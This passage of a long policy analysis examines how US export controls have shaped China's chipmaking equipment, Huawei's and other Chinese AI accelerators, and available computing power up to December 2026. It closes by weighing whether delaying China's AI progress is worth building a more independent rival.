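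Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chip equipment market is uncertain. Allen calculates 9.6 percent for 2023, while the House committee gives 14 percent for that year and 6 percent for 2020. An estimate of 25 percent for 2024 looks high. Five foreign companies alone sold China $38 billion of equipment and services that year, so a 25 percent share would have meant Chinese sales of more than $12 billion. Naura and AMEC, two of the largest Chinese toolmakers, together had revenue of about $5 billion. Sales by companies that do not publish accounts may explain part of the difference, or the 25 percent may be a share of the number of machines rather than their value.

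Shivakumar and colleagues also say that the 35 percent beats the Made in China target of 30 percent. But the roadmap set that target for 14- to 20-nanometre equipment, so strong sales of machines for older chips do not meet it.

Revenue shows less of a break in 2022. Naura's sales rose from 6.1 billion yuan in 2020 to 14.7 billion in 2022 and 29.8 billion in 2024, while AMEC's rose from 2.3 billion to 4.7 billion and then 9.1 billion. Both companies grew slightly faster in the two years before the October controls than in the two years after. Allen found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers also grew very fast before and after 2022, but somewhat more slowly after. He suggests that earlier American measures had already made customers eager for Chinese machines, and that the 2022 rules then made it harder for the toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice.

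Both sides agree that customers' behaviour changed. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy Chinese equipment even when foreign machines are better. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, say the American rules "turbocharged" efforts to stop using American machines. Two American equipment companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report and stand to gain from looser rules. But its finding fits YMTC's efforts in 2019 and the changes of supplier that Crosignani and colleagues traced.

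Huawei can no longer order chips from TSMC and has tried to develop the chip industry it needs within China. According to the House committee, it has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019. It also works closely with SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker that raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary.

### Ordinary memory and HBM

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, has also made progress. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory packaged in November 2025 in some of Huawei's best phones. It was about one generation behind the Samsung memory in other versions of the phones, which Samsung has made in large quantities since 2022. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production with its next process (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). CXMT was not on the Entity List in late 2025 and could buy many machines that SMIC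 could not, so it is not a good example of success under a full ban.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make because the manufacturer has to stack many thin DRAM chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad chip can ruin the stack. China's HBM2 belonged to a generation that SK Hynix and Samsung had moved past years earlier.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit China's production of AI chips as much as SMIC's yields do. An analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP projected that Huawei's output of its best AI chip would fall from 800,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if HBM production did not improve. The export ban on HBM has probably caused most of the shortage, since Huawei could otherwise have bought HBM from South Korea.

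### Homemade lithography machines

China has made the least progress in lithography. The House committee wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable immersion DUV machine, so China was missing the roadmap's 2025 date. SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, which belongs to SiCarrier. The machine is meant for 28-nanometre chips, but TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, says SMIC was using it with repeated patterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips. Sources told the newspaper it could in theory reach 5 nanometres, with much lower yields.

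In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory, using parts from older ASML machines. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the prototype will reportedly not be commercially viable before 2030 and that China has often exaggerated such breakthroughs. Even a 2030 machine would be no earlier than the roadmap had planned in 2015, before any ban. That roadmap was surely too optimistic, so the ban may still have sped up the development of a Chinese EUV machine. But if the Dutch government had let ASML deliver its EUV machines, SMIC would have had them for about ten years by 2030.

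China still relies on ASML for advanced chips because Chinese lithography machines are not ready. Ball (2025), a policy analyst testifying to Congress, said that every Huawei chip and all of China's HBM came from factories using ASML's immersion machines. China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). The share fell partly because ASML's sales elsewhere grew fast, and a fifth of its expected revenue for 2026 is still about €9 billion.

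### How much China was still allowed to buy

Chinese factories made their progress mostly with machines they bought legally. The existing rules bar only the most advanced immersion DUV machines from the whole country and restrict older models for particular companies. In 2024, Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales, and China's total purchases from the five leading foreign toolmakers were 66 percent higher than in 2022.

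A list of banned companies is also easy to get around. The United States did not add SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three factories linked to Huawei, to the Entity List until December 2024, and all five toolmakers had counted them among their top Chinese customers in the preceding years. Once a machine is in China, its owner can pass it to another factory. Chinese factories have reportedly improved older ASML machines with better wafer stages, optics and sensors from secondary suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

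CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute conclude that leaks in the controls explain China's progress better than the denial of technology does. They are probably right about the chips themselves, because SMIC's advanced lines run on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, while Chinese toolmakers have sold mainly to factories making older chips.

The American Enterprise Institute overestimates what China's lithography machines can do. It calculates that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable machines in 2024, and that these could process several million 7-nanometre wafers. This assumes that the machines run at full speed all year and print nothing else. Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million large chips. Even at a yield of 20 percent, with 60 chips per wafer, that would take only about 130,000 wafers. If lithography machines were what limited production, China could already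 make many times as many AI chips as Huawei planned, so the limit must be something else, such as yields, a shortage of other equipment, or the factories' need to use most of their machines for ordinary chips.

It is hard to tell from this record how China would have responded to a complete ban. SMIC would almost certainly have made fewer advanced chips. Chinese toolmakers might have won customers faster. Allen suspects that the rush to stockpile foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. But the toolmakers would have had fewer foreign machines to study and fewer foreign parts to build with. Allen argues that partial controls are the worst choice for the United States, because they give China nearly as much reason to become self-sufficient as strict controls do but hold it back much less.

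### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close these gaps by denying China essential chipmaking equipment that it cannot build itself. The original bill would ban immersion DUV sales to all of China, restrict servicing, and set stricter rules for five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and CXMT. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States applied its own to their companies. According to TrendForce, a later version dropped a China-wide ban on one type of etching machine, a ban that had particularly threatened Japan's Tokyo Electron.

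Much of the debate is about restricting servicing, because that would affect machines already in China. ASML's machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and CNAS expects China's DUV machines to deteriorate significantly within a year without it. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and Chinese factories could offer them jobs. Parts such as the lasers that produce the DUV light would be harder to replace, although at least one Chinese company makes them.

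The bill could help or hurt China's chip industry, depending on the machine. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and coating machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a ban on foreign ones would mostly give their Chinese makers new customers. China has no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines, and losing them might stop its advanced chipmaking for some years. This supports restricting only a short list of machines, much as Levin and her colleagues recommended after studying CoCom.

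ASML has warned that the US bill to tighten chip equipment exports to China would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. ASML has a large business to protect. Its warning is also more plausible for etching tools than for the lithography machines it makes. CNAS replies that China is already trying as hard as it can, and the House committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could use more state money well. But Chinese factories can still buy more domestic machines than they do now, and they probably would if they could not get foreign ones.

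The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. If Congress delays it, Chinese factories will have more time to buy machines and spare parts, as they did before the Dutch rules tightened in 2024.

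## China's AI chips from the first ban to December 2026

Chinese companies were designing AI accelerators before the United States banned their sale to China. Huawei released the first version of CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, in 2018 and launched the Ascend 910, a chip for training models, in 2019. TSMC made the 910 until 2020, when the American measures that cut off Huawei's supply of phone processors also cut off its supply of this chip. Most Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and easier to program. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

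### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any accelerator as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. The rule set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia got around it by slowing the data exchange and leaving the rest of the chip almost unchanged. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 of the resulting A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department banned both in October 2023.

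Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H200's calculating speed but very fast memory. That made it poor for training models but good for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped these sales too, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed this decision in July, and in August President Trump defended the change by calling the H20 "obsolete".

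In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to about ten Chinese companies.

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's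 H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American-owned companies.

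### Beijing turns the chips away

When the United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chips, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making them. The Chinese government also kept out the H200. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold none in China by mid-May 2026. Nvidia later shipped small batches, but they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter, so they probably totalled at most a few tens of thousands of chips. In its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

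Brookings offers several reasons for the Chinese government's refusal. Officials seem willing to accept somewhat worse AI models for a few years in return for a strong chip industry. They similarly kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years while China UnionPay built a good network. They also saw the United States approve the H20, ban it and approve it again within two years, and concluded that it might do the same with the H200. These are inferences about what officials think, but the government's behaviour fits them.

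In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Later events fit this explanation less well, because the United States then offered much better chips and Chinese officials still blocked nearly all purchases.

Chinese chipmakers gained new customers because of both American and Chinese policy. Until April 2025, American rules kept the best foreign chips out of China, but Chinese companies bought as many of the permitted ones as they could. Since that summer, the Chinese government has kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell, which protects Huawei and its competitors as an import ban would. The two policies are connected, because the H20 episode gave Beijing good reason to distrust American supplies. Still, American export controls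 do not account for all the growth in Chinese chip sales after mid-2025.

### Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's

Huawei's main chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is meant for reading a user's question, which takes a great deal of calculation. The 950DT is meant for writing the answer, which requires fetching the model's data from memory again and again. The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, the leading chip at the start of 2026.

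| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak calculations per second, with 4-bit numbers | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Price | Perhaps $20,000 | About $40,000 |
| Chips joined by the fastest network | 8,192, planned for late 2026 | 72 |

The B300 calculates almost seven times as fast as the 950DT but moves data only twice as fast, so the 950DT does relatively well at jobs that depend on memory. ABC News reports that analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. That is fair for the 950DT's memory, but it calculates only about half as fast as even the H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia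 AI chip reign* (2026). If the chip cost $20,000 before the increase, as Epoch AI guessed, a dollar now buys more than five times as much calculating speed from Nvidia as from Huawei.

On paper the 950 is also slower than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, with about two-thirds of its computing power. Unlike the 910C, though, it can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which saves time when running a model. McGuire takes the lower computing power as a sign that SMIC is struggling to make good accelerators. Epoch AI's explanation is that many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, which had made them for Huawei through another company, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei built the 950 with two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665, probably because SMIC's yields are better on smaller pieces. The 950 is better evidence of indigenization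 than the faster 910C because it relies less on TSMC.

Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation. Its next chip is the Ascend 960, which it announced in September 2025 for release at the end of 2027. By October 2026 Huawei expected to release one version in early 2027 and another in the third quarter. The 960 should be its first chip to beat the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. On this schedule Huawei stays three to four years behind. The gap in speed grows because Nvidia is improving its chips faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

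Since SMIC cannot print much finer patterns, Huawei has also begun stacking two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It started with a phone processor in 2026 and expects to use the method in Ascend chips in 2030. This is a sensible way around the controls, because much of the equipment for joining the layers is still uncontrolled. Huawei says it will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Density is only part of performance, so this is a narrower claim than matching the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips, which is how Brookings describes it. Epoch AI expects such a stack to use more power and cost more, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much finer circuits in 2028.

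### Larger systems and weaker software

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with a fast network, and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to link 8,192. At peak speed, one SuperPoD would equal about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

But Huawei's advantage is smaller than the number of linked chips suggests. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects them in groups and then connects the groups. Data crossing the SuperPoD must pass through shared links that may be congested. The design works well if programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks that better systems and networks are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calls systems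 Huawei's most competitive area, but says there are too few results from real use to tell how much they help. McGuire points out that Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027 even if it produced millions of chips.

Software is a bigger weakness. Nearly all AI developers learned to program with CUDA, Nvidia's software, which Nvidia has spent years improving with its heaviest users. In a separate article, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. The export controls may help China improve it. A Chinese lab that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has to report faults in Huawei's CANN software and help fix them, much as a chip designer cut off from the best factory has to help a local one. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core programs for CANN, and in autumn 2026 it released tools to help other developers use Huawei's Ascend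 chips. Huawei's chip division says that software has become a considerably smaller barrier in the past 18 months. It has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek probably would not have done this work unless it expected to use the chips.

### Cambricon, Biren and the internet companies

Huawei has many Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk has counted the chips each had shipped by 2026, or by mid-2025 for some of the smaller companies. It expresses the chips' computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

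| Company | Chips shipped | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Baidu | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 10,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,000 |

Huawei made about half the chips, but they supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power. Biren, which Chinese investors once saw as a possible rival to Nvidia, had delivered less computing power than a single large order of foreign chips. Biren and Moore Threads, a company founded by Nvidia's former head in China, both design graphics processing units (GPUs), the flexible type of chip that Nvidia sells.

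Most of the more successful companies make specialized chips that do fewer things more efficiently. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* argues that the controls caused this choice. They probably encouraged it, but Google has made its own specialized AI chips for years with full access to TSMC, and Chinese companies would have had the same reasons to try even without the controls. The choice suits companies that mostly run models for large numbers of users, since research on new models benefits more from a GPU's flexibility. But developers in China may have to adapt their programs to several incompatible kinds of chip, and no single Chinese company gets all the benefit of their work in the way Nvidia does with CUDA.

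Another reason Alibaba and Baidu design chips is to avoid depending on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing and AI. Alibaba says its newest accelerator, the Zhenwu M890, is three times as fast as its predecessor. Cambricon hopes to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, about three times as many as it had shipped in all previous years combined, but Tom's Hardware warns that factory capacity and a memory shortage may prevent this. The companies compete for the same scarce supplies, so if one makes more chips, another may have to make fewer.

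### Who sells the most chips in China

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. For 2026, it expects Nvidia to have 8 percent and Huawei about 50 percent. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 gives Huawei 62 percent, Cambricon 14 percent, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5 percent each. Huang has said that Nvidia's share has dropped to zero, which was nearly right even after the small H200 shipments.

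In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. He admitted that figures for Nvidia were hard to get, but his claim agrees with both banks' estimates. He also said that Huawei could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers and would not threaten Nvidia abroad for some time.

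Huawei sells every accelerator it can make, so keeping Nvidia out cannot have increased Huawei's output much in 2026. Its market share rose largely because Nvidia's sales disappeared. The Chinese government's protection may matter more later, since a company with assured customers can invest in factories and software with less risk.

Huawei has a large share, but of a rather small market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects to sell $12 billion of AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, or about $12 billion every ten days.

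### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

McGuire estimated the total computing power of the chips Huawei and Nvidia produce, because Huawei could in principle make up for slow chips by making more of them. He multiplied the number of chips by the advertised power of each. No one outside Huawei knows its output, so he used two scenarios. In the high one, Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and would make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The low one halved these numbers. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would increase production by half each year.

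In the high scenario, Huawei produced about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and would produce 4 percent as much in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The ratio would fall even though the number of chips Huawei makes grows faster than Nvidia's. In 2025 Huawei made 18 chips for every 100 of Nvidia's, and each had a little over a quarter of the computing power of an average Nvidia chip. By 2027 it would make about 40 for every 100, each with a twentieth of the computing power.

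Epoch AI's later estimates show that McGuire was nearly right about the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia, though some of his quantities were wrong. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production in 2025 at 800,000 chips, the same as McGuire's high scenario. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis had already projected 805,000, so that scenario was not double the highest public estimates, as McGuire had described it. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, halfway between McGuire's scenarios, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, fewer than he assumed. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even with the most favourable assumptions in Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach only 6 percent.

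Both estimates rely on published specifications, so they are not fully independent. If Ascend chips fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do, both estimates are too favorable to Huawei. DeepSeek's engineers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, though according to its specifications it has more than three-quarters of the H100's computing power.

Other forecasts were much more pessimistic about Huawei's production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the main limit, and the analysis cited by the House committee projected that output of Huawei's best chip would fall sharply in 2026. HBM did run short, but Huawei designed the 950PR to work with slower, more plentiful memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. About a third of the total still relies on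 foreign HBM, mostly from stocks that Chinese companies built up before the December 2024 ban. Those stocks will soon run out.

Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. That figure is too low to be a forecast because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, but it shows how much Huawei depends on finding substitutes. Measured by how fast the chips move data, which matters more for running models, Huawei's output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

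Including other companies in the comparison would not improve China's position. McGuire estimates that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12 percent to Huawei's computing power, while Google's chips add 34 percent to Nvidia's.

### What three million H200s would have added

McGuire used these figures to argue against selling China the H200. In his scenario, Nvidia would ship three million of the chips to China in 2026, about 9 percent of its output measured by computing power. That would be more computing power than Chinese companies could make in any single year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

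His calculation holds up well. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so three million H200s would equal three million H100s. That is more than three times the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and it would roughly double what Chinese companies had by ChinaTalk's count. But three million was only an illustration, and China took very few H200s. By discouraging purchases, it gave up far more computing power in 2026 than Huawei could produce.

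McGuire concludes that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. Huawei's gap with Nvidia does not prove this by itself, because Huawei and most other chip companies were already far behind Nvidia before the controls. A better test is to compare Huawei's production with the chips Chinese companies would probably have had without the controls. Nvidia used to get 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China. If Chinese customers had received a fifth of its output in 2026, they would have had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia alone, five times Huawei's estimated production. This baseline is rough, since American companies now outbid almost everyone for Nvidia's chips and China's share might have fallen anyway. But even half that amount would be well over twice Huawei's estimated production.

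Huawei would also have sold far fewer accelerators in that case, though it might have made better ones at TSMC. The controls thus brought forward large-scale Chinese production and left Chinese companies with much less computing power. Beijing's own refusals have since reduced that computing power further.

### How much computing power Chinese companies can use

ChinaTalk estimated that the AI chips available to Chinese companies, as distinct from China's annual production, totaled about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of the world's supply. A second estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models need, was almost the same. The likely range is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

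Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, made up the largest part, about one million. Chinese-designed chips accounted for about 900,000, and legally imported ones for about 460,000. Smuggled chips probably made up most of the remainder, though nobody can count them reliably.

Foreign chips therefore supplied about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies, even as Huawei was overtaking Nvidia in sales within China. Market-share figures exclude the rented chips because a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Malaysia does not count as a sale in China.

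Observers disagree about how much the rented chips matter. Brookings considers the reported use of foreign data centres marginal and cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who argues that Chinese companies can now meet their needs with domestic chips. ChinaTalk's figures suggest otherwise, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That doubt seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, which they can do quickly if they are in the same data centre.

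### Running models and training them

Chinese labs use domestic chips mainly for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that leading Chinese models were running on Huawei and Cambricon chips by late 2025, and that developers were starting to train a few models on domestic chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Ascend chips and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other customers may have to wait. According to Morgan Stanley, the Ascend 950 and Cambricon's latest chip produce text 50 to 150 percent faster than the H20. Chinese companies therefore lost less by refusing the H20 in 2026 than they would have a year earlier.

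Training is harder. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text. All the chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can delay the rest. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

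Post-training, a later and usually smaller step than initial training, teaches a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. In June 2026 a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The details in Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, come from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. If the account is accurate, the chips can now handle training traffic on a moderate scale. This does not show that they could have trained V4-Pro from the beginning, which would have taken many more chips and much more time. In September 2026 DeepSeek and other leading labs still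 trained their models largely on Nvidia chips.

### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only months. In June 2026, Brookings put the models' lag at several months. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months.

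Chinese labs have kept the lag in models so much shorter partly by writing efficient software and renting American chips. They have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In the second half of 2026, American companies became better at preventing this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as suddenly losing methods they had long depended on.

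The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its largest model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said that new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size. The company says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times as large, so the chip shortage may again be producing more efficient software.

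Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times, it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. This is a private company forecast relayed by unnamed people, and it describes the worst case, since Moonshot might still get some licensed computing power abroad or more domestic chips. But if the forecast is roughly right, domestic chips could not come close to replacing the rented ones in the near future, which is hard to reconcile with Triolo's view.

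Within days, the rule led data centres in Asia to start looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But existing contracts can run until mid-February 2027 without a licence, so Chinese labs probably still had most of their rented chips in early December 2026.

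## Whether the time gained is worth a more independent rival

Chinese companies probably have much less computing power than they would have had without the American controls, but more of it now comes from Chinese factories. Whether the United States should welcome this trade-off depends largely on when AI becomes powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage.

### The case for a temporary lead

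Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known case for delay in January 2025. He expected AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If Chinese companies could not get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a short lead into a lasting one.

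Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so Amodei has a commercial reason to want them short of chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that computing power is China's main chokepoint, but warns that the American advantage will last only if government policy preserves it. That policy has been erratic so far. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calculates that a recent change in the American rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

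A lead could also give a cautious developer time to stop and test its systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries whose AI research speeds up as their systems improve. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. In the model, then, keeping the follower short of chips lets the leader pause for more than seven extra months before losing its lead. But the numbers are illustrative, and American companies also race each other, so they might not use a longer lead to be cautious.

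Chips matter less in Gan's model while the leader is still advancing. Gan assumes that a country must quadruple its research computing to double its research speed. A follower that lost three quarters of its chips would do its own research at half speed, but its total progress would at first fall by only about 9 percent, because most of it comes from copying the leader. In reality copying takes chips too, but the figure still suggests that a government trying to slow a follower should worry about distillation at least as much as about chip sales.

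The historian Chris Miller doubts that more trade would have left China less capable of making its own chips. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that without the controls SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and bought many more. It would then probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would have expected lower profits and invested less, as they have in older kinds of chips.

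Miller underestimated Huawei because he relied on an American official's figure of 200,000 AI chips for 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. His baseline is still persuasive for chipmaking machines, because buying them lets a country make more chips, whereas buying finished chips reduces its need to make its own.

### The case that denial builds a competitor

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with corporate supporters. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. But he objects that customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia pay for the development of its Chinese competitors, and that programmers who learn Huawei's software stop contributing to Nvidia's. He also points out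 that companies cannot plan a data centre around chips that the next administration may ban. The damage to American suppliers can therefore outlast the ban.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, contrasts Amodei's view with that of Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies. Thompson thinks the value of the controls depends on when the most important advances arrive. If they take ten years or more, he expects China to have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls would mainly have cost American companies revenue and sped up China's progress. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst whom the paper also quotes, likewise expects the restrictions to help China in the long run unless AI changes something important soon.

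In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They argue that denying China a technology is useful only while China wants it, and that Chinese companies can often manage with something nearly as good. Some of their evidence is weak, such as a Peking University transistor said to run 40 percent faster than TSMC's best, and a chip made from carbon nanotubes. Both are laboratory results, and a factory would have to make billions of such transistors at a reasonable cost before either could replace a foreign chip.

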